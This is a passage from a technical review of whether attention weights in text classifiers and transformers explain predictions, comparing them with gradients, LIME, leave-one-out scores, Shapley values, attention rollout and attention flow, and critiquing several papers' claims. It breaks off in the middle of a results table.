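Attention ranks two tokens in the same order as the absolute values of their fixed-attention contributions unless the token with less attention has a large enough readout to make up the difference. A token with twice the attention of another has the larger contribution as long as the other token's readout is less than twice as large. "Film" has twice the attention of "superb", but the readout of "superb" is twenty times as large, so attention ranks them in the wrong order.

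If every token has the same readout $u$, attention weights rank the fixed-attention contributions correctly, because each contribution is $a_i u$. But deleting a token has no effect, whatever its weight, because the remaining tokens still average to $u$. Every leave-one-out score is therefore 0. Every Shapley value is $u/n$, because only the first token to enter changes the payoff.

For leave-one-out scores, the factor $a_i/(1-a_i)$ grows with attention, so ranking tokens by absolute score would match ranking them by attention if every readout were equally far from $F$. This requires the tokens with readouts above $F$ and those with readouts below it to each receive half of the total attention. Two-token texts don't need this condition. Deleting one token leaves the other's readout, so the scores are $a_1(u_1-u_2)$ and $a_2(u_2-u_1)$, and their sizes are proportional to attention whenever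 the readouts differ. The three-token example shows that this proportionality doesn't extend to longer texts.

A narrower guarantee holds for Shapley values. If two tokens have the same readout, and it is higher than every other token's, the one with more attention has the higher Shapley value because it raises the average more in any coalition with other tokens. Checking any of these conditions requires the readouts, which an attention heatmap doesn't show.

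### Gradients and LIME in a trained one-layer classifier

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) derives explicit formulas for a trainable version of this model. The classifier has several attention heads, each of which takes its weights from the query of a classification token. It averages the heads' outputs and labels a review positive if the result is above zero. The paper computes one attention weight per word by taking either the mean or the maximum over the heads. For one review, both versions rank "popular" as the most important word, but none of the other methods does. Every method gives "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and input-times-gradient mark its contribution as negative.

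For one head, with $W_v$ and $W_k$ as the matrices that produce values and keys, $q$ as the query and $e_i$ as the token's embedding, their gradient is

$$\nabla_{e_i} F = a_i\left[\,W_v^\top w + \frac{u_i - F}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,W_k^\top q\,\right]$$

The first term is the effect of changing the token's value vector, and the second is the effect of changing its attention weight. Since $a_i$ multiplies both, larger attention tends to come with a larger gradient. When $u_i$ is close to $F$, only the first term remains. It is $a_i$ times a vector that is the same for every token, so the length of the gradient ranks the tokens exactly as attention does. Lopardo and colleagues exclude the Euclidean length from this agreement, but with a single head it is also proportional to $a_i$. A high correlation between attention and gradient length can therefore arise from the architecture alone, regardless of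 what the model has learned about the words. Lopardo and colleagues caution that the relationship may not hold in deeper models.

Input-times-gradient brings the readout back in. If the layer has no bias terms, as the paper assumes, the score is

$$e_i^\top \nabla_{e_i} F = a_i\big[u_i + r_i\,(u_i - F)\big]$$

where $r_i$ is the token's raw attention score. Holding the attention weights fixed, as Jain and Wallace did in their classifiers, removes the second term and leaves $a_i u_i$. The difference can reverse a sign: "film" would get a negative score if its raw score were above about 0.38.

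LIME removes words by substituting a placeholder for unknown words. Lopardo and colleagues approximate its coefficient for a word that occurs once, again with one head, as

$$\beta_i \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\big(a_i u_i - a_{h,i}\,u_{h,i}\big)$$

Here $a_{h,i}$ and $u_{h,i}$ are the weight and readout of the placeholder at that position in a text made only of placeholders. The theorem assumes that all words are distinct, that value vectors and attention scores stay within fixed bounds, and that the text is long but fills a shrinking share of an even longer input window. A word scores near zero if the placeholder would have contributed about the same, so the choice of placeholder affects the explanation.

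The factor of 3/2 appears to be a mistake. Under the theorem's assumptions, padding fills most of the window, so replacing a word barely changes the softmax denominator and the output is close to a sum over words. A linear regression on that sum recovers its coefficients, so the factor is 1. The proof gets 3/2 because it treats every number of removed words as equally likely even when word $i$ has survived, but that survival makes fewer removals more likely.

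The formula also leaves out dilution, the slight change in attention to every other position when a word is replaced. Over the whole window, these changes can add up to as much as the main term. Including them gives a coefficient of about $a_i(u_i - F) - a_{h,i}(u_{h,i} - F)$. Lopardo and colleagues report a good match in their experiments, with an average distance of 0.808 between the predicted and actual lists of coefficients, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing the size of the coefficients.

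Their conclusion that a token with a readout of zero has no influence, however much attention it receives, holds for its fixed-attention contribution but not for the effect of deleting it, which includes dilution. If "film" had a readout of 0, deleting it would still raise the output from 0.30 to 0.75.

They also trained a classifier with six layers and six heads, which reached 82.22 per cent accuracy on IMDb. For one negative review, the Pearson correlation between LIME coefficients and average attention in the first layer was −0.424. Using the coefficients' absolute values changed it to 0.672. One review can't establish how strong the relationship usually is, but it illustrates how much a comparison can depend on whether the coefficients keep their signs.

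### The size of the value vectors

In a full transformer, each head adds a vector to a token's representation, and later layers process it further, so there is no single readout per token. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, made a related correction without one. They wrote the output of a head at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$ after the head's output matrix has transformed it. Instead of $a_{ij}$ alone, they measured the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert$. A large weight on a very short vector adds little to the sum.

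Kobayashi and colleagues applied this analysis to BERT, using 992 Wikipedia sequences that averaged 122 tokens. Earlier work had found that BERT gives a lot of attention to its separator token, a marker placed between passages, yet changing those weights barely affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vectors tend to be short where its attention weights are large (the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69). The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token and −0.25 for commas and full stops. Once they took vector length into account, all of these tokens generally contributed little, so a heatmap of BERT's raw attention would exaggerate their role.

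Rarer words also tended to have longer vectors. Vector length had a correlation of 0.75 with frequency rank, where a higher rank means a rarer word, compared with 0.06 for the attention weight. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words mainly through the value vectors, which a heatmap doesn't show. In a German-to-English translation model, the weighted lengths also matched words to their translations more accurately than attention weights did.

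For ordinary words, the correction for vector length may be modest. The correlation between attention weight and vector length was only −0.06, and lengths typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times the average. Within that range, one vector can be at most about 1.6 times as long as another, which isn't enough to reverse the order of two words if one has twice the attention of the other.

Length is still an incomplete measure of contribution. In the three-token example, the lengths are 0.06, 0.60 and 0.30. They rank the absolute contributions correctly, but they have no sign, so "awful" appears to support a positive review. With many dimensions, a long vector may also point in a direction that the readout ignores, so the readouts can vary far more than the lengths.

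### Different weights with the same output

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows that for long texts, the output of an attention head does not determine its weights. In the three-token example, weights of 0.10, 0.61 and 0.29 also give an output of 0.01 + 1.22 − 0.87 = 0.36. These weights are positive and sum to 1, but "film" now receives the least attention instead of the most.

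A head combines $n$ transformed value vectors, which span at most $d_v$ dimensions, where $d_v$ is the length of a value vector. If $n$ is larger than $d_v$, the weights can change in at least $n - d_v$ independent directions without changing the output. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 removes at most one of these directions. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough change in any remaining direction keeps them positive. BERT's heads have $d_v = 64$, so with 128 tokens each row of weights has at least 63 such directions.

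Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which subtracts the component of the weights that has no effect on the head's output. In BERT, effective and raw attention are identical for texts under 64 tokens, and their correlation falls as texts get longer. Effective attention doesn't have the large peak at the separator token that raw attention has in the middle layers. This agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found, but the two corrections differ because a token with a tiny value vector keeps its full effective attention in a short text.

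Effective attention can be negative and doesn't have to sum to 1. In the three-token example, it is about 0.003 for "film", 0.055 for "superb" and −0.083 for "awful". Each value is the token's readout multiplied by 0.028, so the original weights affect these values only through the output of 0.36. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction, efficient attention, which gives a unique set of weights that still form a probability distribution.

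A further objection, from *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), is that Brunner and colleagues considered only how a head uses its weights and ignored how queries and keys generate them. The queries and keys have a limited number of dimensions, so a head may be unable to produce some of the alternative weights, and the size of the keys affects whether the weights are identifiable.

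Two sets of attention weights that produce the same output for the full text can also produce different outputs when a word is deleted. Removing "film" changes the output from 0.36 to 0.75 under the original weights, but only to 0.39 under the alternative ones. The choice of weights can therefore affect leave-one-out scores and Shapley values even when it doesn't affect the output for the full text.

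### Repeated tokens and additive models

People often use importance scores as if a word with a score of 0.6 adds 0.6 to the output wherever it appears. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski et al., 2024) proves that a transformer without positional embeddings (the vectors that encode each token's place in the text) can't behave this way except in trivial cases.

The proof considers a text that repeats one word. All $k$ copies have the same key, so each receives attention of $1/k$. They also have the same value vector $v$, and the weighted average is

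$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{k}\, v = v$$

for every $k$. Nothing that reaches the rest of the network depends on the number of copies, so "perfect" and "perfect perfect" must produce the same output. An additive model would have to change its output with the second copy, unless the word has a weight of zero there. The same argument applies to each head, and it carries over to deeper networks because every layer passes identical vectors to the next.

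A trained four-layer BERT model, which does have positional embeddings, behaved much as the proof predicts. It gave scores of 2.5 to both "perfect" and "perfect perfect", −2.6 to "worst" and 0.0 to "worst perfect". In an additive model, even one whose word weights depend on position, the equal scores for "perfect" and "perfect perfect" would mean that "perfect" adds nothing in second place, so "worst perfect" should score −2.6 rather than 0.0.

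The theorem doesn't cover such a model. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) uses the same duplication argument to show that transformers without positional embeddings can't count, and notes that a simple positional embedding removes the restriction. A special token can also supply the missing information. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) constructs a head that gives equal attention to a start token and everything after it, so the start token's share of the attention reveals the position. BERT's classification token also breaks the premise that every position holds the same token, though Leemann and colleagues treat it as an ordinary token.

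They reply that the network after the attention layer would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, and there are far too many texts for a network of realistic size. But an additive model doesn't have to undo the softmax separately for each text. A head with equal weights can compute both the average of the word scores and the start token's share of the attention. Dividing the average by that share gives the sum, and a feed-forward network can approximate this division over a limited range of text lengths. Transformers with positional embeddings or a start token can therefore be approximately additive, but whether training makes them so is an empirical question.

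Leemann and colleagues tested this on artificial texts averaging 15 words, drawn from a ten-word vocabulary. An additive rule set the probability of each label. The trained transformers gave almost the same output however many times "perfect" was repeated, whereas ordinary fully connected networks followed the rule well. Such repetitions were very unlike the training texts, in which only one word in twenty was "perfect". On more typical texts, a linear approximation of a one-layer BERT model had a mean squared error of 0.263, compared with 0.073 for their proposed alternative. For a one-layer GPT-2 model, the errors were much closer, at 0.203 and 0.169.

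### Two scores per token

That alternative is SLALOM, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model. It gives each token a value score, which is the output for that token alone, and an importance score, which a softmax converts into the token's weight in the average of the value scores. The value score corresponds to the readout in the one-layer model, and the importance score corresponds to the raw attention score. SLALOM estimates the importance scores from the model's outputs, so in a deeper transformer they need not match the attention weights of any head.

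Outputs for different texts, such as those made by deleting tokens, can reveal both scores, including attention weights that a single output leaves undetermined. In the three-token example, the outputs for single tokens give the readouts. The output for "film" and "superb" together is 0.733, two thirds of the way from 2.0 to 0.1, so "film" must have twice the attention of "superb". A second pair that includes the third token gives that token's relative attention. In general, $2m - 1$ outputs are enough for a vocabulary of $m$ tokens if the model has exactly this form and its output isn't constant.

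The two scores also behave differently in trained sentiment classifiers. Leemann and colleagues compared them with word weights from a simple model based on how often each word occurs in positive and negative reviews. The rank correlation, averaged over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, was 0.643 for the value scores and 0.338 for the importance scores. Whether a word was positive or negative, and how strongly, thus appeared mainly in the value score, which attention heatmaps don't show.

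The SLALOM paper measured fidelity by removing up to ten tokens from a text and using each method's scores to predict the change in output. A version of SLALOM fitted for this purpose had up to 70 per cent less squared error than the next best method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the tokens. The comparison favours SLALOM because it has two numbers per token where the others have one, and because it was fitted to texts with up to five random deletions, similar to those in the test. Even so, the result supports the claim that a single score per token predicts the effect of deletions poorly.

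SLALOM's advantage was smaller or absent when only the ranking of tokens mattered. Leemann and colleagues combined its two scores into one, deleted the highest-ranked tokens first, and scored each method by the resulting drop in the prediction. On IMDb, the SLALOM version with the best fidelity scored 0.866 and SHAP scored 0.868. On Yelp restaurant reviews, that version scored only 0.687, compared with 0.854 for SHAP and 0.801 for a faster version of SLALOM fitted to two-token texts.

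The combined score is proportional to $a_i u_i$, the token's contribution with attention held fixed. Leemann and colleagues present it as the effect of slightly reducing a token's presence, but their derivation gives $a_i(u_i - F)$, and the step that drops $F$ isn't valid in general. For "film", $a_i u_i$ is 0.06 and $a_i(u_i - F)$ is −0.156.

### Shapley values of a model that isn't additive

Shapley values are still defined for transformers despite the theorem, because a transformer gives a payoff for every coalition under any removal rule that produces a valid input. Leemann and colleagues discuss computing Shapley values for SLALOM, which isn't additive either.

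Shapley values are nevertheless poor predictors of the effect of deleting individual tokens when tokens interact. In the three-token example, an additive model using these values would predict an output of 0.135 + 1.632 = 1.767 for "film" and "superb", but the actual output is 0.733. It would also predict that deleting "superb" lowers the output by 1.632, but the actual drop is only 0.70. The values still satisfy Shapley's four properties, but none of those properties guarantees accurate predictions when some tokens are removed.

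Leemann and colleagues also report that SHAP fails to recover the additive rule behind their artificial data. The rule gives each "perfect" a weight of 1.5, but for BERT and GPT-2 the estimated Shapley values were higher than that in short repetitions and lower in long ones. Correct Shapley values would follow this pattern if the model's output stayed the same regardless of the number of copies. For example, if the output is always 2.5 and the empty text has a payoff of 0, then by symmetry two copies get 1.25 each and five copies get 0.5 each. The values differ from the rule because the transformer did not learn it.

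## Attention flow and its claim to be a Shapley value

In a transformer with many layers, the upper layers apply their attention weights to vectors that the lower layers have already mixed, so a large weight at the position of "waste" may have little to do with that word. Attention rollout and attention flow both trace the weights back through the layers to the input words. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argued that raw attention weights and rollout can't be Shapley values, but claimed that attention flow is one. Two later papers found faults in their argument and proposed repairs.

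### How words mix from layer to layer

Brunner and colleagues measured how much of each input token remains in the vector at its own position. They took the gradient of that vector with respect to every input token and divided each gradient's length by the sum of all the lengths, so the contributions add up to 1. In BERT, the median contribution of a position's own token was 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the twelfth and last. In the first three layers, a position's own token was always the largest contributor, but in the last two layers, some other token contributed more at 30 per cent of positions.

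A last-layer vector can still identify its word even though most of its content comes from other words. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from last-layer vectors back to input embeddings and looked for the nearest token in the same text, which was the right one 93 per cent of the time.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, ran into this problem with a small transformer that reads the beginning of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. The task is convenient because the answer depends on a known word ("key") and the text often contains a misleading one ("cabinets"). The six-layer model is right 96 per cent of the time, yet its attention weights are almost uniform above the third layer. In a heatmap of those layers, the model would appear to hardly distinguish between the words.

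### Rollout and flow

Both of their methods start by correcting the weights for the residual connection. If $W$ is the attention matrix, averaged over the heads, and the rows of $V_l$ are the vectors entering the layer, then

$$V_{l+1} = V_l + W V_l = (W + I)\,V_l$$

The rows of $W + I$ sum to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema halve them and use $A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$. Each position's weight on itself is therefore at least 0.5. The formula leaves out the value matrices and the feed-forward network.

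Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues tested the assumption of an equal split in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021). They split the output of each attention block, including the residual connection and the normalisation step that follows, into a part from the position's own vector and a part from all the others, and compared the lengths of the two. The other positions accounted for 18.8 per cent on average in BERT and 16.2 per cent in RoBERTa, a related model. The equal split implies 48.6 and 47.9 per cent, and raw attention weights imply more than 95. The equal split therefore corrects the raw weights in the right direction, but not nearly far enough. The error also compounds across layers. If a position's own vector contributed the BERT average of 81.2 per cent in each of 12 layers, the route that stays at that position throughout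 would carry about 8 per cent of the total, but with the 51.4 per cent implied by the equal split, it would carry only 0.03 per cent.

An invented two-layer model illustrates how the two methods use the corrected weights. Its input is a classification token and the words "awful" and "waste", and only the classification token's vector is used after the second layer.

| Attention from | to classification token | to "awful" | to "waste" |
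|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2: classification token | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Layer 1: classification token | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1: "awful" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1: "waste" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Rollout treats each weight as a proportion and multiplies the matrices of the two layers. For "awful" this gives 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.28. The score for "waste" is 0.32 and the classification token gets the remaining 0.40.

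Attention flow treats each attention weight as the capacity of a pipe. No pipe can carry more than its capacity, and whatever enters an intermediate position must leave it. An input token's score is the largest flow that can run between it and the chosen position in the upper layer. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the score for "awful" is the sum of the limits of its three paths, 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. In deeper networks, several paths may share a pipe, and adding up their limits would exceed its capacity, so the calculation needs a maximum-flow algorithm.

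"Waste" also gets 0.6, so the two words tie under flow, while their rollout scores differ slightly. Abnar and Zuidema noticed the same tendency in their model, where flow spread its scores over a set of heavily attended tokens and rollout was more focused. They warn that both scores would favour the first tokens of a text in a decoder, where a token can attend only to itself and earlier ones.

Flow also takes much more computation than rollout. By their estimate, the computation grows with the square of the text's length for rollout and with the fourth power for flow, so doubling the length multiplies it by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), which compares several explanation methods, leaves flow out for this reason.

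### Agreement with blanking and gradients

Abnar and Zuidema checked the scores against two other importance scores on 2,000 test sentences. The first, which they call blank-out, is a leave-one-out score that measures how the probability of the correct answer changes when a marker for unknown words replaces a token. The second is the gradient. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's tau but is computed from the ranks themselves, not from pairs of items.

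| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out: raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Blank-out: rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Blank-out: flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradient: raw attention | 0.53 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Gradient: rollout | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
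| Gradient: flow | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

From the second layer up, both methods correlate far better with the importance scores than raw attention does. In the sixth layer, which the classifier uses for its prediction, their correlation with blank-out scores is about 0.70, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. This is good evidence that raw attention does poorly in deep layers partly because it doesn't track how earlier layers mixed information from the input tokens.

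But raw attention in the first layer, where the weights still apply to single words, already reaches 0.69, so tracing the weights gains almost nothing over reading the first layer on this task. The drop from 0.69 to 0.32 in the first column is also odd. At that layer the corrected scores differ from raw attention only by the residual term, which halves every weight and then adds 0.5 to the classification token's own weight. The order of the other tokens doesn't change, so the whole drop seems to come from moving the classification token to the top of the ranking. These figures are averages, and the results vary a lot between sentences, with reported spreads of 0.22 to 0.52.

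The advantage nearly disappears in a second model, a DistilBERT classifier for film reviews. On 100 samples, the correlation with gradients in its last layer was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, each with a spread of about 0.2. Correlations this low mean that none of the three ranks the words much as the gradient does, though Abnar and Zuidema call flow and rollout "slightly better" here. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* adds that Abnar and Zuidema compared their methods only with raw attention, and never on a benchmark that assigns relevance independently of the model.

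### Proposition 2

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky sought a stronger result than a correlation. In their Proposition 2, the players are the tokens (or hidden vectors) of one layer. They run a maximum-flow algorithm once on the whole attention graph and call the flow leaving player $i$ its outflow, $|f_o(i)|$. The payoff of a coalition is the value of the flow "when only permitting flow through players in the coalition". The proposition states that each player's outflow is its Shapley value.

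The proof rests on one step. Blocking player $i$ removes exactly $|f_o(i)|$ from the total, whichever other players are present, because the flow "is only calculated once" and players in the same layer have no connections to each other. Hence

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = |f_o(i)| \quad \text{for every } S \text{ without } i$$

and the average over all orders of entry is $|f_o(i)|$ as well. The players have to come from one layer because flow that passes through a player in the first layer passes through another in the second. Counting it twice would make the values add up to more than the payoff.

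If the flow stays the same when a player is removed, the game is additive, and any list of numbers can be the Shapley values of an additive game. The proof would work equally well for a flow far below the maximum. However, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky present the result as a fact about the network, and say that removing one player leaves the others' outgoing flow unchanged because the players are parallel. That would be a substantive property if it still held when the flow could adjust.

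### Tokens that compete for capacity

Metzger and colleagues used a small example to show that the claim that attention flow is a Shapley value doesn't hold. In it, a node gives attention of 0.5 to each of two tokens, $o_1$ and $o_2$, but receives only 0.5 from the layer above. Each token can send 0.5 into the node, but the node can pass on only 0.5 in total. If a coalition's payoff is the largest flow its members can send, then $o_1$ alone has a payoff of 0.5, $o_2$ alone has 0.5, and the two together still have 0.5.

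| Order of entry | Change from $o_1$ | Change from $o_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $o_1$, then $o_2$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| $o_2$, then $o_1$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A maximum-flow algorithm may return 0.25 and 0.25, 0.5 and 0, or 0.4 and 0.1, since each of these sends the full 0.5. If it returns 0.5 and 0, two tokens in identical situations get different scores, so Metzger and colleagues conclude that the method may violate the symmetry property. Whether it does depends on the payoff. In the game with a frozen flow, $o_1$ contributes 0.5 and $o_2$ contributes nothing, so the tokens aren't symmetric and the formula correctly gives them different scores, although nothing in the model justifies treating them differently.

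The example also undermines an application that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest. They argue that if a token has no flow in one layer but some flow in the layer below, the null player property shows that the model had already extracted all of the token's information about the label. But $o_2$ can have zero flow in a solution merely because the algorithm happened to fill the pipe from $o_1$, even though $o_2$ could have filled it by itself.

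Metzger and colleagues fix the problem by running a separate maximum-flow calculation for each token, with that token as the only source, and defining a coalition's payoff as the sum of its members' results. (Abnar and Zuidema had also computed flow token by token, so Proposition 2 was about a different quantity from Abnar and Zuidema's.) Many flows can reach a given maximum, but the maximum is a single number, so each token's score is well defined and tokens in identical situations get identical scores. In the example, both tokens get 0.5.

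The drawback is that the scores no longer describe a flow that the network could carry. The two tokens have a combined payoff of 1.0, but the node can carry only 0.5. In the model with "awful" and "waste", the separate flows are 0.8 for the classification token and 0.6 for each word. These total 2.0, although the weights leaving the top position sum to 1. Efficiency holds only because the payoff is additive, and Metzger and colleagues themselves call the result trivial. Three years later, Eggen and colleagues still cite Ethayarajh and Jurafsky as having shown that attention flows are Shapley values.

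One could instead recompute the maximum flow for every coalition and average each token's marginal contribution over all the orders in which the tokens can be added. This gives a game in which tokens do interact, and its Shapley values always correspond to some maximum flow, because adding the tokens one at a time and increasing the flow at each step produces a maximum flow for each order, and an average of maximum flows is also a maximum flow. But this requires a maximum-flow calculation for each of the $2^n$ coalitions, or for a sample of them, so it loses the fast exact calculation that made attention flow appealing to Ethayarajh and Jurafsky.

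### Many maximum flows

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, made the more general objection that a maximum-flow problem often has more than one solution. Any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution, so there are then infinitely many. The table below shows how much this can matter in the two-layer model. It compares rollout with what each token can receive in a single maximum flow from the classification token, and with the Shapley values of the game that recomputes the flow for every coalition.

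| | Classification token | "awful" | "waste" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Separate maximum flows | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Possible share of one maximum flow | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0 to 0.60 | 0 to 0.60 |
| Shapley value with recomputed flow | 0.467 | 0.267 | 0.267 |

Rollout is one of the maximum flows. It sends one unit out of the top position and divides it in proportion to the weights, and since no position ever holds more than one unit, no connection carries more than its weight. This holds at any depth, so the total flow from a classification token is 1 for every text, as long as each row of weights sums to 1. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede that total flow doesn't measure whether a prediction is correct but say that it reflects the model's confidence. It can't do so here, because it is always 1. The total can vary if every position in the last layer is a source,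 but it then depends on how much the paths compete for capacity.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht use that second arrangement. They connect all the positions of the last layer to an added source and all the input tokens to an added sink, then build a second version with every connection reversed and the source and sink swapped. Both versions have the same capacities and the same maximum flow, so a well-defined method should give the same token scores for both, but the scores differed for every sentence they tested.

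Different flows don't always lead to different scores. In a small artificial network from Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, with four layers and three tokens, the two solutions take different routes through the middle but both give the tokens scores of 0.85, 0.93 and 0.93. The comparison on real sentences is more informative because the scores a user would see did differ there.

They infer that the scores can't be Shapley values, since Shapley values are unique. This goes slightly too far, because each solution defines its own additive game. They also make a sounder complaint, that the method is not well defined, because the attention weights alone don't determine which payoff it uses. The choice of payoff depends on the details of the algorithm.

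### The log-barrier repair

Their remedy adds a term to the objective so that only one solution is best. Let $F$ be the total flow, $f_e$ the flow on connection $e$ and $u_e$ its capacity. Their problem amounts to maximising

$$F + \mu \sum_e \big[\log f_e + \log(u_e - f_e)\big]$$

for a small positive $\mu$. The logarithms fall towards minus infinity when a connection is nearly empty or nearly full, so they push every flow away from both limits. The added term is strictly concave, which guarantees a single solution, and as $\mu$ shrinks that solution approaches a maximum flow. In Metzger and colleagues' example, the solution has to treat the two tokens alike, because swapping them would otherwise produce a second solution that is just as good. In the limit it gives 0.25 to each, which here matches the Shapley values with recomputed flow.

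The limiting flows don't always equal the Shapley values. Suppose the node gives the two tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and can pass on a total of 0.4. The recomputed payoffs are 0.4 for the first token, 0.3 for the second and 0.4 for both, so the Shapley values are 0.25 and 0.15. With the barrier on the attention connections alone, the limiting flows are about 0.27 and 0.13. Choosing the maximum flow with the smallest sum of squares on those two connections also guarantees a unique solution, but gives 0.20 and 0.20. The barrier makes the reported flow unique, but nothing in the attention weights justifies preferring that flow to another maximum flow.

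Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's Theorem 3.1 states that the barrier method's scores are Shapley values. The payoff is again the sum of the members' outflows in a single flow computed for the whole graph, and the proof repeats the step from Proposition 2 that blocking one player doesn't affect the others. The theorem is true for the same reason as Metzger and colleagues' version, and it would be equally true of the values 0.20 and 0.20.

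### Gradients as capacities

Besides the attention weights, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht try two other sets of capacities: the gradient of the model's output with respect to each attention weight, and that gradient multiplied by the weight. In both cases they set negative values to zero and average over the heads. Unlike scores from raw attention weights, the resulting scores depend on the model's output, and so on the class. This change probably matters more in practice than the barrier does, since the version that multiplies weights by gradients did best in most of their masking tests, well ahead of plain attention flow with the same barrier.

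The reason for using such numbers as capacities is less clear. Eggen and colleagues use the same product in their own attention-based payoffs and justify it as a first-order estimate of what each attention weight adds to the output. Such estimates are meant to be added together, but a maximum-flow algorithm lets the smallest number on a path limit the flow along it, even though a small gradient in one layer doesn't limit the effect of a weight in another. Setting negative gradients to zero also removes evidence against the predicted class.

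For the sentence "although this dog is not cute, it is very smart", plain flow spread its scores almost evenly, whereas both gradient versions highlighted "cute" and "smart". Azarkhalili and Libbrecht count this in favour of the gradient versions. The example makes the gradient scores more plausible but is not evidence that they are more faithful.

### Flow through the graph and the model's prediction

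Both repairs remove the scores' dependence on arbitrary choices by the algorithm and treat interchangeable tokens alike, which is useful in any explanation. But the payoff is still a sum of flows, so the four Shapley properties apply to flow through the attention graph rather than to the prediction. A token that adds no flow may still affect the prediction in ways the graph omits, such as by changing other tokens' attention weights.

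Ethayarajh and Jurafsky accepted this substitute mostly because it takes less computation than Shapley values of the model's output. In practice the saving may be small. On the 12-token sentence about the dog, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht report 2.30 seconds for attention flow, 2.34 for KernelSHAP and 0.15 for rollout. KernelSHAP's time depends on the number of samples. It estimates Shapley values of the model's output, which is what most users want.

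Metzger and colleagues give an example of how far the two quantities can diverge. They computed attention flow for a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, using only the flow that reaches the classification token. The classifier gave "John is a good killer" a probability of 0.895 for negative and 0.008 for positive. Adding a smiling emoji changed these to 0.098 and 0.585. In both versions "killer" had the highest flow of any ordinary token, and the emoji's flow was low, although some individual heads directed all of their attention to it. If the payoff were the probability of "positive", the emoji's leave-one-out score would be 0.577, and that change would enter its Shapley value directly, but the flow payoff doesn't include it.

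## Rank correlations between attention and importance scores in trained classifiers

Attention weights aren't the Shapley values of a model's output, but they could still be a useful explanation if they ranked words in roughly the right order. Whether they do depends on what the model has learned, so no general proof can settle it. Jain and Wallace tested this on trained models by comparing attention with gradients and leave-one-out scores. They didn't compute Shapley values, but the leave-one-out score is one term of the Shapley formula, so their results provide indirect evidence about them. Most of their models were recurrent classifiers with a single attention layer, a standard design in 2019 that transformers have since largely replaced.

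### Tasks, encoders and procedure

Seven of the datasets have two classes. The models labelled film reviews as positive or negative (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST, and IMDB), detected tweets about adverse drug reactions, told baseball posts from hockey posts (20 Newsgroups) and world news from business news (AG News), and identified diabetes or the type of anaemia from hospital discharge summaries. For question answering, Jain and Wallace used CNN articles with a missing name to fill in and three tasks from bAbI, a set of artificial stories with questions that require one, two or three facts. In the last dataset, SNLI, the model decides whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

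They compared three encoders. In a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), each hidden state can depend on the whole text. An averaging encoder transforms each word's embedding separately, so each hidden state depends on only one word. In a convolutional encoder, each hidden state depends on a window of up to seven words. The paper's tables cover the first two encoders, and the convolutional results are in an online supplement.

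In "Attention is not Explanation" (2019), Jain and Wallace calculated a gradient score and a leave-one-out score for every token in each test text. They then computed Kendall's tau between the attention weights and each set of scores, and averaged it over the texts in each predicted class.

Jain and Wallace compute the gradients with the attention weights held fixed. They argue that this matches what a heatmap shows, because the score then measures how much the output would change if a word changed slightly while the attention stayed as displayed. Leave-one-out scores don't require this assumption, because the model recomputes its attention after each deletion.

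### Weak correlations for recurrent encoders

For BiLSTMs, the mean tau between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and between attention and leave-one-out scores from 0.05 to 0.44. For averaging encoders, the mean tau between attention and gradients was higher, at 0.48 to 0.84. The table gives six of the datasets in order of text length. Where a cell has two values, the first is for texts the model assigned to class 0 (such as negative reviews) and the second is for those it assigned to class 1.

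| Dataset | Mean length in tokens | BiLSTM: tau with gradients | Share of texts with significant tau | BiLSTM: tau with leave-one-out | Averaging encoder: tau with gradients |
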